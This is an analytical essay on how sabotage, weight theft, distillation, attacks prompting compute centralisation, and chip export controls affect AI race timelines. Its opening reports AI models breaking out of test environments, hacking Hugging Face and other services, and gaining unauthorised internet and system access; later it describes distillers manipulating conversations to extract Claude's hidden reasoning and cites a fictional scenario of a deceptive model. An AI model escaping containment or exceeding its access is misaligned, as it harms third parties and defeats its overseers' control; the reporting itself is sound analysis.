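The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

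OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

Anthropic also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and has since resumed most of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents.

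Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its next model, Astra, would have been ready without the August pause, so the pause cannot be assumed to have delayed it by two weeks. The release date was already unclear when the company announced the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but gives no number of days.

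The delay could be shorter than the pause, because OpenAI did not halt all research and its staff could work on other parts of the model. It could also be longer, because some work remained on hold after the two weeks and engineers spent time on security that they might have spent on research. Astra's hacking abilities also required stronger safeguards before release, which might have held the model back even without the July incident.

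In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest statement of a planned delay. ABC News reported the announcement in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

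By that standard, the 37-day delay from a hidden 10% loss would matter in a close race. But even Anthropic's figure is a delay to the start of training. Researchers can improve their methods while they wait, so the finished model may reach a given capability less than six weeks late.

A pause planned by the developer also harms a project less than sabotage, which would destroy some of the work and might come at the worst moment. But a company under attack by a rival state might be less willing to stop for weeks to make sure its systems were safe.

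### Why an exposed method tends to work once

Once a victim discovers how an intruder got in, it can close that route and search for similar weaknesses elsewhere. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly across its research systems and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. During the September pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

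Such repairs can protect other developers too. The agents' discoveries included a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. A saboteur who had relied on that flaw could no longer use it against any laboratory that installed the update.

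A laboratory can remain vulnerable after it closes one route of attack. OpenAI's September incident came only weeks after its August overhaul. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A well-resourced state could probably keep finding ways in, though each time it was discovered it would have to start again against a more careful opponent. Wildeford adds that a developer can move training to other facilities, so even a successful cyberattack may stop a project only temporarily.

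Covert sabotage could therefore cause a long delay only if the attacker repeated it or kept it hidden. Delaney's threshold for a successful campaign is a setback of at least six months. If each incident caused a 17-day delay, the attacker would need eleven of them, all on training runs that the project could not do without. A hidden 10% loss of productivity would have to last five years to cause the same setback.

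## Whether theft slows the victim or only speeds the thief

A developer whose model is stolen can continue its research immediately, because the thieves have only taken a copy. Theft and sabotage both narrow the gap between rivals, but theft does so by speeding up the follower rather than slowing the leader. The victim of theft slows down only if it responds in a way that delays its own work, such as by locking down its laboratories. Copying seems to have helped some Chinese developers go faster, though the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

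### What a thief gains from weights, methods and outputs

Stolen weights help the thief soonest because they are a finished model, possibly one that the owner has not released, which the thief can run, adapt or train further without paying for the original training. But weights don't include instructions for building a successor, and the thief needs many chips to run the model at scale. Wildeford judges that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and that this could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

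Stolen methods take longer to help the thief, who still has to train a model with them. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, methods six months ahead of the thief's own help as much as having about 1.9 times as many chips (the square root of 3.5). The benefit carries over to later models, until the thief's researchers would have found the same methods themselves.

A model's outputs are the easiest thing to take, because anyone who can query the model can collect them. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from hackers and disloyal staff, but as CNAS (2026) points out, distillation, which trains another model on those outputs, bypasses these defences.

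A distilled copy is also less useful than the original. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, published in The Straits Times. The article describes distillation as a way to pass selected skills to smaller, cheaper models. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips. It also works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers has little to fear from it, although hackers might still steal the weights.

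### How quickly the thief falls behind again

Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and steals the leader's weights. On that day the two are level. The rival has fewer chips, though, so from then on it advances at 60% of the leader's speed. After six months the leader has made six months' progress and the rival has made 3.6, which puts the rival where the leader was 2.4 months earlier. If s is the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's, then

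gap after t months = (1 − s) × t

The table compares this with the outcome without the theft, assuming the same 60% speed. The gap is how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level.

| Months since the theft | Gap with the theft | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6 months |
| 6 | 2.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 12 | 4.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 15 | 6 months | 12 months |

After 15 months the rival is as far behind as it was before the theft, but it still reaches every later milestone ten months sooner than if it had stolen nothing. This is because the theft gave it, in a day, progress that would have taken ten months at its own speed. The theft doesn't change when the leader reaches each milestone, or when anyone first reaches a given capability, unless the rival becomes faster than the leader.

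A rival that stole a new model every six months would never be more than 2.4 months behind. The leader would then be paying for most of the progress that both made.

The example assumes that the stolen model is useful at once, which overstates the thief's gain, because the rival's engineers would need time to get an unfamiliar model running well on their own chips. But a model that is good at AI research might raise the rival's speed as well as its starting point. At 80% of the leader's speed, the rival would be only 1.2 months behind after half a year. Under intelligence recursion, the rival's shortage of chips would limit that gain in speed.

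### Distillation by Chinese developers

The accusations that American AI companies published in 2026 mostly concern model outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time.

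MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic caught it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier can evidently start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as the model appears, though the training that follows takes much longer.

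Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a later, larger set of campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training environments and to research new model designs. Such help could speed up even a developer that never trained on Claude's answers.

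Anthropic says that distillation gives a lab advanced capabilities in a fraction of the time it would take to develop them independently, but gives no figure. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for chip export controls.

The American government has made the same claim without a figure. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and credit it with "significantly shorter AI development timelines". Some of the detail looks unreliable. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release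 until late September 2025.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's architecture instead. Chinese commentators reject the charge more broadly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a standard industry technique and sees the allegations as an attempt to hold China back.

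Counts of exchanges measure how much a developer collected but don't show how much sooner it finished a model, so they can't settle this dispute. A better test is what happens when a developer loses access. Anthropic tightened its defences during 2026 and said early evidence showed that distillers could harvest 90% to 99% less data, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

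By November some of the accused companies were behind schedule. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, adds that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. If so, access to the outputs of American models had been speeding these companies up.

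This is the best available evidence that copying helps the copier, but it rests on unnamed sources and is confounded by an American rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The sources expected the rule, which took effect on 19 November, to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. They also thought Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Before the rule, Z.AI had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, which suggests that all other causes, including the safeguards, had delayed it by about a month.

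Copiers can also switch to another company's models. One source said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. IBTimes UK relays unverified reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had earlier moved from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same reason. A defence that only one company adopts may therefore do little more than delay the copier for a few weeks while it adjusts.

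### What the lag between countries can reveal

The time by which Chinese models trail American ones may be only a rough measure of how much theft helps. Wildeford's figure of about six months for 2022 to 2025 implies that Chinese developers were advancing about as fast as American ones. At 60% of the American speed, they would have fallen another 14 months behind over those three years.

Copying may have helped Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips. But they could also read published research, rent chips abroad, engineer their models to need less computing, and skip approaches that had already failed for others. Their lag behind the leader reflects all of these, so it does not measure the effect of theft alone. A change in the lag would be just as ambiguous, since the lag can also shrink because the leader has slowed down.

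If a developer copies the skills that popular tests reward, its scores may make its model look closer to the frontier than it is on other work.

The lag is more useful for estimating what stolen weights are worth. The thief in the example gained six months of progress because it was six months behind the leader, and a thief two months behind would have gained two. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also reduce the gain. If one is only a few months behind the best secret model, stealing the secret model saves only those few months.

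### What strict security costs

The victim's largest loss of time probably comes from trying to prevent the next theft. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. When RAND published the scheme in 2024, some of what it recommended for level 5 did not yet exist, including specialised hardware to protect the weights while the model runs. Some experts RAND consulted thought level 3 would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

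At the higher security levels, researchers would have to wait for approval before running certain experiments or installing a tool. Fewer of them could use the newest model, and teams would see less of each other's results. Engineers might have to rewrite outside software that they could no longer trust, and in-house replacements tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than tools with thousands of users. These restrictions would slow a laboratory more once AI systems did much of its research, because restricting use of the newest model would then reduce the labor available for that research.

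Suppose these measures slow the leader in the earlier example by 10% and prevent any further theft. After a year, the leader has made 10.8 months' progress and the rival, still at 60% of the leader's original speed, has made 7.2, so the leader is 3.6 months ahead. With looser security it would have been 4.8 months ahead, a gain of 1.2 months, but only until the next theft erased that lead.

On the same numbers, a leader that expected a thief to steal everything at the end of the year would be better off with any security that reduced its speed by less than 40%. Fear of theft could therefore slow a leader a great deal. The leader's security measures would also delay worldwide progress, which the theft itself would not.

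Defences against distillation seem much less burdensome. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how some distillers edited the earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. Anthropic now blocks such edits for new accounts on several models and for all accounts on its latest ones. Some legitimate customers have to adjust their software, and those who use a stopgap setting may pay for much longer outputs. The burden falls mainly on customers, and there is no sign that the defence slows Anthropic's research.

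A developer could go further and stop selling its best models to the public. It would then lose revenue that might have paid for chips, as it would if customers switched to a cheaper copy. Either loss could eventually slow the developer, but how much would depend on how readily investors replaced the lost money.

### Whether easy theft encourages racing

Theft also affects how fast developers choose to go, and there are two opposing views of its effect. One view is that easy theft gives states less reason to race. A state that reaches advanced AI first gains little if its rival has a stolen copy within weeks, and the rival has less to fear from coming second. On this view, better security would give both states more reason to race.

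*Against racing to AGI* uses a payoff table to set out the case for racing, which it then disputes. Two states each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The table leaves out theft. Suppose that when only one state races, the other steals the result with probability p, and that both then end up with 2, as if both had raced. The lone racer can now expect 4 − 2p and the other state 2p. If p is more than a half, racing alone yields less than the 3 that each gets when both hold back. A state that trusts its rival to hold back should then do the same, but one that expects its rival to race should still race unless theft is certain to succeed. Theft this likely to succeed would make mutual restraint stable once each side expected the other to hold back, but it would not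 end the race by itself. The threshold of a half depends on the paper's exact payoffs, and only their order is meant to be taken seriously.

The other view is that theft makes the leader hurry. A leader might be eight months from superintelligence at full speed, while its rival needs 18 months just to match the leader's present model. The leader can work at half speed, spend the rest of its effort on safety and negotiation, and still finish in 16 months, before the rival matches that model. If the rival steals the model, it catches up at once. With a fifth of the leader's chips, it might need 40 months for the remaining work, which would still leave the leader plenty of time. But neither side can predict well how long that work would take, and a leader that thought the rival might finish in ten months would have a strong reason to go at full speed.

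How much a short lead matters largely determines whether theft does more to shrink the winner's prize or to add pressure to hurry. If AI improves gradually, a thief has time to use its copy, so the winner's prize is smaller. If a lead of a few weeks can decide the contest, the winner may keep the prize despite the theft, leaving only the pressure to hurry.

A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford's article, describes stealing weights as "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it shrinks the capability gap between states. This makes sense if the danger states fear is a rival far ahead of them, since theft can remove it as well as sabotage can, without any bombing. But a theft that doesn't slow the victim would not meet Delaney's six-month threshold. The difference matters to anyone who worries about humans losing control of AI, because sabotaging the leader would postpone dangerous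 capabilities, whereas theft would give them to another state.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027. The US president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI developer in return, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing into one isolated and heavily guarded site. The American company tightens its security and continues its work. Later, when its staff suspect that a newer model is deceiving them, the fact that the Chinese project is close behind becomes an argument against pausing. These events are fictional, so they are not evidence of how often theft would succeed or counter-attacks would fail, but they illustrate how a theft could leave the victim's research intact and still make the victim less willing to slow down.

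## How a limited attack can speed a rival up

An attack destroys some of a country's AI chips, but it can also change what the government does with the rest. In the United States, many firms own AI chips and use a large share of them to serve customers. If an attack frightened the government into giving most of the surviving chips to the best laboratory, that laboratory could have more computing power for research than it had before the attack, and its progress could speed up.

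### From attack to centralisation

The argument is that an attack shows a government that has treated AI as a commercial matter that a rival considers it worth risking a war over, which prompts the government to take charge. It then centralises compute by moving chips from customers and weaker firms to one project. If the project gains more chips this way than it lost in the attack, it reaches advanced AI sooner.

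Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the political part of this sequence in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration of American laboratories might "cause a big stir", and that by about 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. But he expected the government to become heavily involved in any case, as officials grew frightened of AI itself. His forecast therefore only weakly supports the claim that attacks are what mobilise governments, and covert sabotage can do so only after someone discovers it.

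The strike model assumes that the government gives the leading laboratory 90% of the compute that survives and 90% of everything built afterwards, and that the laboratory uses all of it for research. In the model, this concentration of compute nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack and more than cancels the delay from weaker attacks on the supply chain alone. One example given with the model is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, that instead alarms the US government into giving the leading laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

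### A worked case

Suppose the leading laboratory holds 25% of its country's compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, the share the strike model assumes. That leaves about 16% of the national total for its research. An attack then destroys half of the country's compute, and the government gives the laboratory 90% of what is left. The laboratory now has 45% of the old national total, all of it for research, which is about 2.9 times its research compute before the attack.

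If f is the fraction destroyed, c the share of the remainder that the government hands over, s the laboratory's original share and u the fraction it spent on customers, then

research compute after ÷ research compute before = c(1 − f) / (s(1 − u))

The laboratory breaks even when the attack destroys about 82% of national compute. Below that it gains. The result is sensitive to how much the laboratory held at the start:

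| Leader's share of national compute | Research compute after a 50% loss, compared with before | Break-even loss, if 37% had gone to customers | Break-even loss, if 10% had gone to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 times | 93% | 90% |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 82% | 75% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 65% | 50% |
| 70% | About the same | 51% | 30% |

Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories at present, so a government responding to an attack would have plenty to reassign to them. It also thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years. An attack would then be likely to speed a rival up by less, because much of the compute would already be concentrated through the market.

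To add growth in compute to the example, suppose national compute triples each year, the leader would otherwise have kept its 25% share, and the government centralises on the day of the attack. The next table shows how centralisation changes the effects of the three attacks from the earlier arithmetic, each with losses of 90%.

| What the attacker destroys | Without centralisation | Leader's research compute with centralisation |
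|---|---|---|
| Existing chips, once | Tripled level 3 months late | Below the original plan for one month, then above it |
| Deliveries from then on | Tripled level 21 months late | Above the original plan for 27 months, then below it |
| Both | Every level 25 months late | Every level 6 months late |

This simple arithmetic shows the same main pattern as the strike model. Cutting off deliveries leaves the installed chips intact, so centralisation gives the leader an immediate 5.7-fold increase. The shortage takes more than two years to cancel that gain. To be fairly sure of slowing the leader, an attacker has to destroy both the installed chips and their replacements, and even then centralisation removes about three-quarters of the delay.

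### Moving the work and paying for it

Both calculations assume an instant transfer. A real one would take months, because engineers would have to adapt the laboratory's software to unfamiliar clusters and several kinds of chip. Suppose it took six months, during which the leader had only half its old research compute. The leader would fall behind by three months' worth of computing at its old rate. With 2.9 times its old compute, it would make that up in about seven weeks, ignoring growth. A slow transfer would therefore only delay the gain, unless the project was within months of its goal.

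The US government could not shorten the wait by using its own machines. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in a May letter to congressional leaders that fielding new compute takes much longer than improving a model and that the federal government has underinvested in compute. OpenAI would benefit if Congress bought more compute, but the point about timing still holds. To shorten the wait, Washington would have to take over private data centres while they were running.

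Securing a national project could take longer than the transfer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from existing components might put Chinese-compromised parts inside its most sensitive data centres, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. It also judges security at the leading laboratories to be far below what such a project would need. A government that had just been attacked would probably care a great deal about security. The strike model's author expects such a government to disperse its leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence oversight, which would use up some of the time that centralisation gained.

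Cutting off customers also cuts off revenue. Suppose nobody replaced that money and no new chips arrived. The leader's research compute would jump to 2.9 times its former level and stay there, whereas without the attack it would have tripled within a year. The leader would have less research compute than on its original path after about 11 months, though the total computing it had done for research since the attack would stay ahead for about 20 months. The attack would therefore speed the leader up at first, but a project with several years still to go would finish later than if there had been no attack.

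Continued funding after an attack depends on investors and the state. Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, so even a rich government would struggle to replace all of it. Events in the Gulf offer some evidence that funding can survive an attack. Eight months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres there, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reported that the Emirates still planned their Stargate campus, at a cost of more than $30 billion, and that Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, had just expanded its partnership with Nvidia. State money backs much of this construction, so it is stronger evidence that governments will keep investing than that private investors will.

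### Whether one project would use the chips well

If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the earlier illustration, 2.9 times the chips make a laboratory only 1.7 times as fast. Anything that made its researchers about 40% less productive would cancel the gain.

A government takeover can slow AI development in several ways. Competing laboratories try different methods and learn from one another's successes, and a single project would lose most of that. A government also has to choose the winner in advance. It may pick the firm with the best political connections, or pick the best firm and then run it badly, whereas competition lets the best-run project emerge. It is also not yet clear how to build the first superintelligent system, so a project that stops exploring alternatives may miss the method that works.

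*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard's essay on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, links the fragility of frontier labs to tacit knowledge, which researchers have never written down. A government can take over a building full of chips, but researchers who object to the new management can resign. An attack from abroad might make them more willing to stay than a domestic political quarrel would. It could also push researchers from rival firms to join the national project and bring their ideas with them.

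A 40% loss of productivity would be very large for a project that kept its managers and simply received more chips, but it is more plausible for one that changed managers, moved to secret sites and merged with its competitors in the same year. The strike model includes no such loss, so it probably overstates how much centralisation offsets an attack.

### Law, politics and earlier shocks

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, might allow centralisation in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's, which agencies do routinely. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. Priority orders might get a project new chips sooner, but only the allocation power could reassign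 a whole country's compute, and presidents have barely used it since that war.

Rozenshtein notes that courts distrust claims of sweeping power based on vague wording, and that a company can sometimes obtain a temporary order against the government within days. He argues that the government's legal case is weakest when it demands a product the company doesn't make. Redirecting existing data centres would be closer to what the act plainly covers than forcing a laboratory to retrain its model. A president would also need the act to be in force, and Congress had last extended it only through September 2026.

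Past shocks suggest that governments take control of scarce goods, though seldom to benefit one producer. During the Korean War, the United States rationed aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies and vaccines. The strike model assumes that a government would give nearly the whole national supply to a single firm, which did not happen in either case.

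The war with Iran produced a milder response. An April analysis found that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. President Trump then invoked the Defense Production Act, but chose a section that lets manufacturers cooperate through voluntary agreements. The war strained stockpiles without destroying American factories, so an attack at home might well provoke something stronger. Even so, the response shows that not every security shock leads to seizure.

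Local opposition would be hard to override even in an emergency. New York State has halted new data centres for a year, 16 other states are considering similar bans and at least 100 municipalities have passed their own, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times. Republicans lost several important races in the 2026 midterms to Democrats who opposed building data centres. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, treats politics as the constraint on powering new sites, even after Trump used the Defense Production Act in April to support energy and grid projects.

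These bans mostly affect new buildings, while centralisation would begin with existing ones, so the bans threaten a national project's later growth more than its initial gain. An attack might unite the public behind the project, or it might convince people that a data centre makes their town a target.

### Whether the government would have centralised anyway

An attack speeds the leader up only if it causes a centralisation that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. In the worked case, centralisation after the attack gives the leader 2.9 times its old research compute, whereas centralisation without an attack would have given it 5.7 times. If the country was about to centralise anyway, the attack therefore leaves the leader with about half the compute it would otherwise have had, as a naive calculation would suggest.

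If the government would never centralise unprovoked, an attack that destroys half the compute raises the leader's expected research compute as long as it makes centralisation more than 21% likely. That threshold rises to 41% if the chance of centralisation without an attack is 10%, and to 61% if it is 20%. Once the chance without an attack reaches about 40%, the attack cannot increase the leader's expected compute, even if it makes centralisation certain.

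Americans were interested in a national project well before anyone attacked American AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that such a project could bring the growth of compute forward by about two years. Private spending has increased greatly since then, so government money would probably add less now.

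The Trump administration has shown in 2026 that it will intervene in AI companies, but it has stopped short of centralisation. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Anthropic's technology without restrictions on military use (Bloomberg, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). The dispute ended with the government cutting Anthropic off, declaring it a "supply chain risk" and barring defence contractors from using its models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract (Kahn, 2026). The government favoured OpenAI as a supplier without transferring any chips to it, and harmed one of the country's leading laboratories.

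In June Trump spoke favourably of making the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In November he threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, and Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump intervened, The National reports. Yet the "Super Intelligence Force" he created in October is meant to coordinate government, companies and other groups, and his safety accord with six companies has no legally enforceable limits, according to 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Guardian.

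When the administration has used the Defense Production Act to expand industry, it has mostly offered money. Its five energy determinations of April 2026 authorised loans, guarantees and purchase commitments (Mondaq, *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Free-market groups would resist stronger measures. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes central management of AI even when supporters justify it on security grounds.

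So the United States seems willing to pressure and subsidise AI companies, and perhaps to own part of them, but it has not tried to pool their compute. The chance that it would do so soon without an attack looks fairly low, and an attack is most likely to backfire when that chance is low. The chance of pooling without an attack would rise if officials came to believe that superintelligence was close.

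An American attack might also give China a motive it now lacks to make AGI a national project. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about a single race to AGI, partly because compute and capital are scarce. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet its guiding aim. If the Chinese state redirected chips from other uses after an attack, it would probably face less legal resistance than Washington would, so the acceleration argument may apply to China at least as well as to the United States. But a Chinese national project would start with far fewer chips, and pooling them can't make up for that.

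### The leading project and everyone else

Even where the argument holds, it applies to only one project. In the worked case, the leader's research used 16% of national compute before the attack, and everything else (the leader's customers and all other firms) used 84%. The attack halves the country's total computing. The leader's research still speeds up, but everything else has to share 5% of the old total, a cut of about 94%. Hospitals, software firms and university researchers would lose most of their access to AI, and the country's other AI laboratories would nearly stop work.

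Some AI progress would continue outside the project. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while without halting AI progress, because some of that progress doesn't depend on large clusters in particular places. Centralisation would instead speed up the most advanced system at the expense of the rest. That is the worse outcome for a state that fears a rival's superintelligence, because the leading project is the one it fears. A state mainly worried about economic competition might still count the attack as a success.

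If an attack speeds up the victim's project and the victim was already in the lead, the world reaches superintelligence sooner. If the victim was behind, the world reaches it sooner only if the speedup saves the victim more time than it trailed the leader by.

The attack might also slow the attacker's own developers. If the rival's national project stopped serving customers, other laboratories could no longer distill its newest model by training on its answers. An attacker whose laboratories had relied on such copying would lose that source of progress just as its rival sped up.

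## What chip export controls show about partial denial

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the longest-running attempt to deny a rival part of an AI input, though the controls are open and lawful and so are not sabotage. They also cut deliveries instead of destroying installed chips, and lost deliveries cause most of the delay in the earlier calculation. The controls first left Chinese developers short of compute and then pushed them towards domestic chips, but China's chip industry is still far too small to end the shortage.

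### Four years of controls

The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019 (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*) and restricted AI chips themselves in 2022. The chip rules limited performance, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first two rounds by making weaker chips that it could still sell in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* traces the sequence up to 2025, and the last row of the table adds the 2026 change.

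| Date | What changed | Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could then buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No limits on AI chips | A100 |
| October 2022 | Limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips | A800 and H800, about as fast as the originals but with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on speed | H20, with about 15% of the H200's speed |
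| April 2025 | The H20 came under control too | None without special permission |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, if both governments agree |

President Trump approved H200 sales in principle in December 2025. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country, and an export cap of half the quantity sold to American customers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes deliveries as still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, but that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

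By November the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia gave no reason and has not said whether the halt is permanent.

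That same week the United States extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November and covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit equals the output of roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Data centres already above it have until February to get an American licence or drop their Chinese customers.

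### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s (Nvidia's best AI chip of 2022), or roughly 14% of the world total. The estimate is the sum of four sources of supply.

| Source | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
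| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work China's AI systems do rather than on chip sales, gives almost the same total. Its author admits to much guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck. The measure also counts only arithmetic speed, which undervalues the H20. That chip has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running finished models.

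More than half of this compute reached Chinese companies by routes that the controls failed to stop or did not yet cover. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a slightly lower share for 2026, with 24% of China's compute rented abroad and 22% smuggled, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, has traced chips reaching China through universities and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

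Without the rented and smuggled chips, China would have had less than half as much compute. If its compute triples every year, as in the earlier examples, permanently losing that share would delay it by about eight months in reaching every later level of compute, so these chips have saved it roughly that much time.

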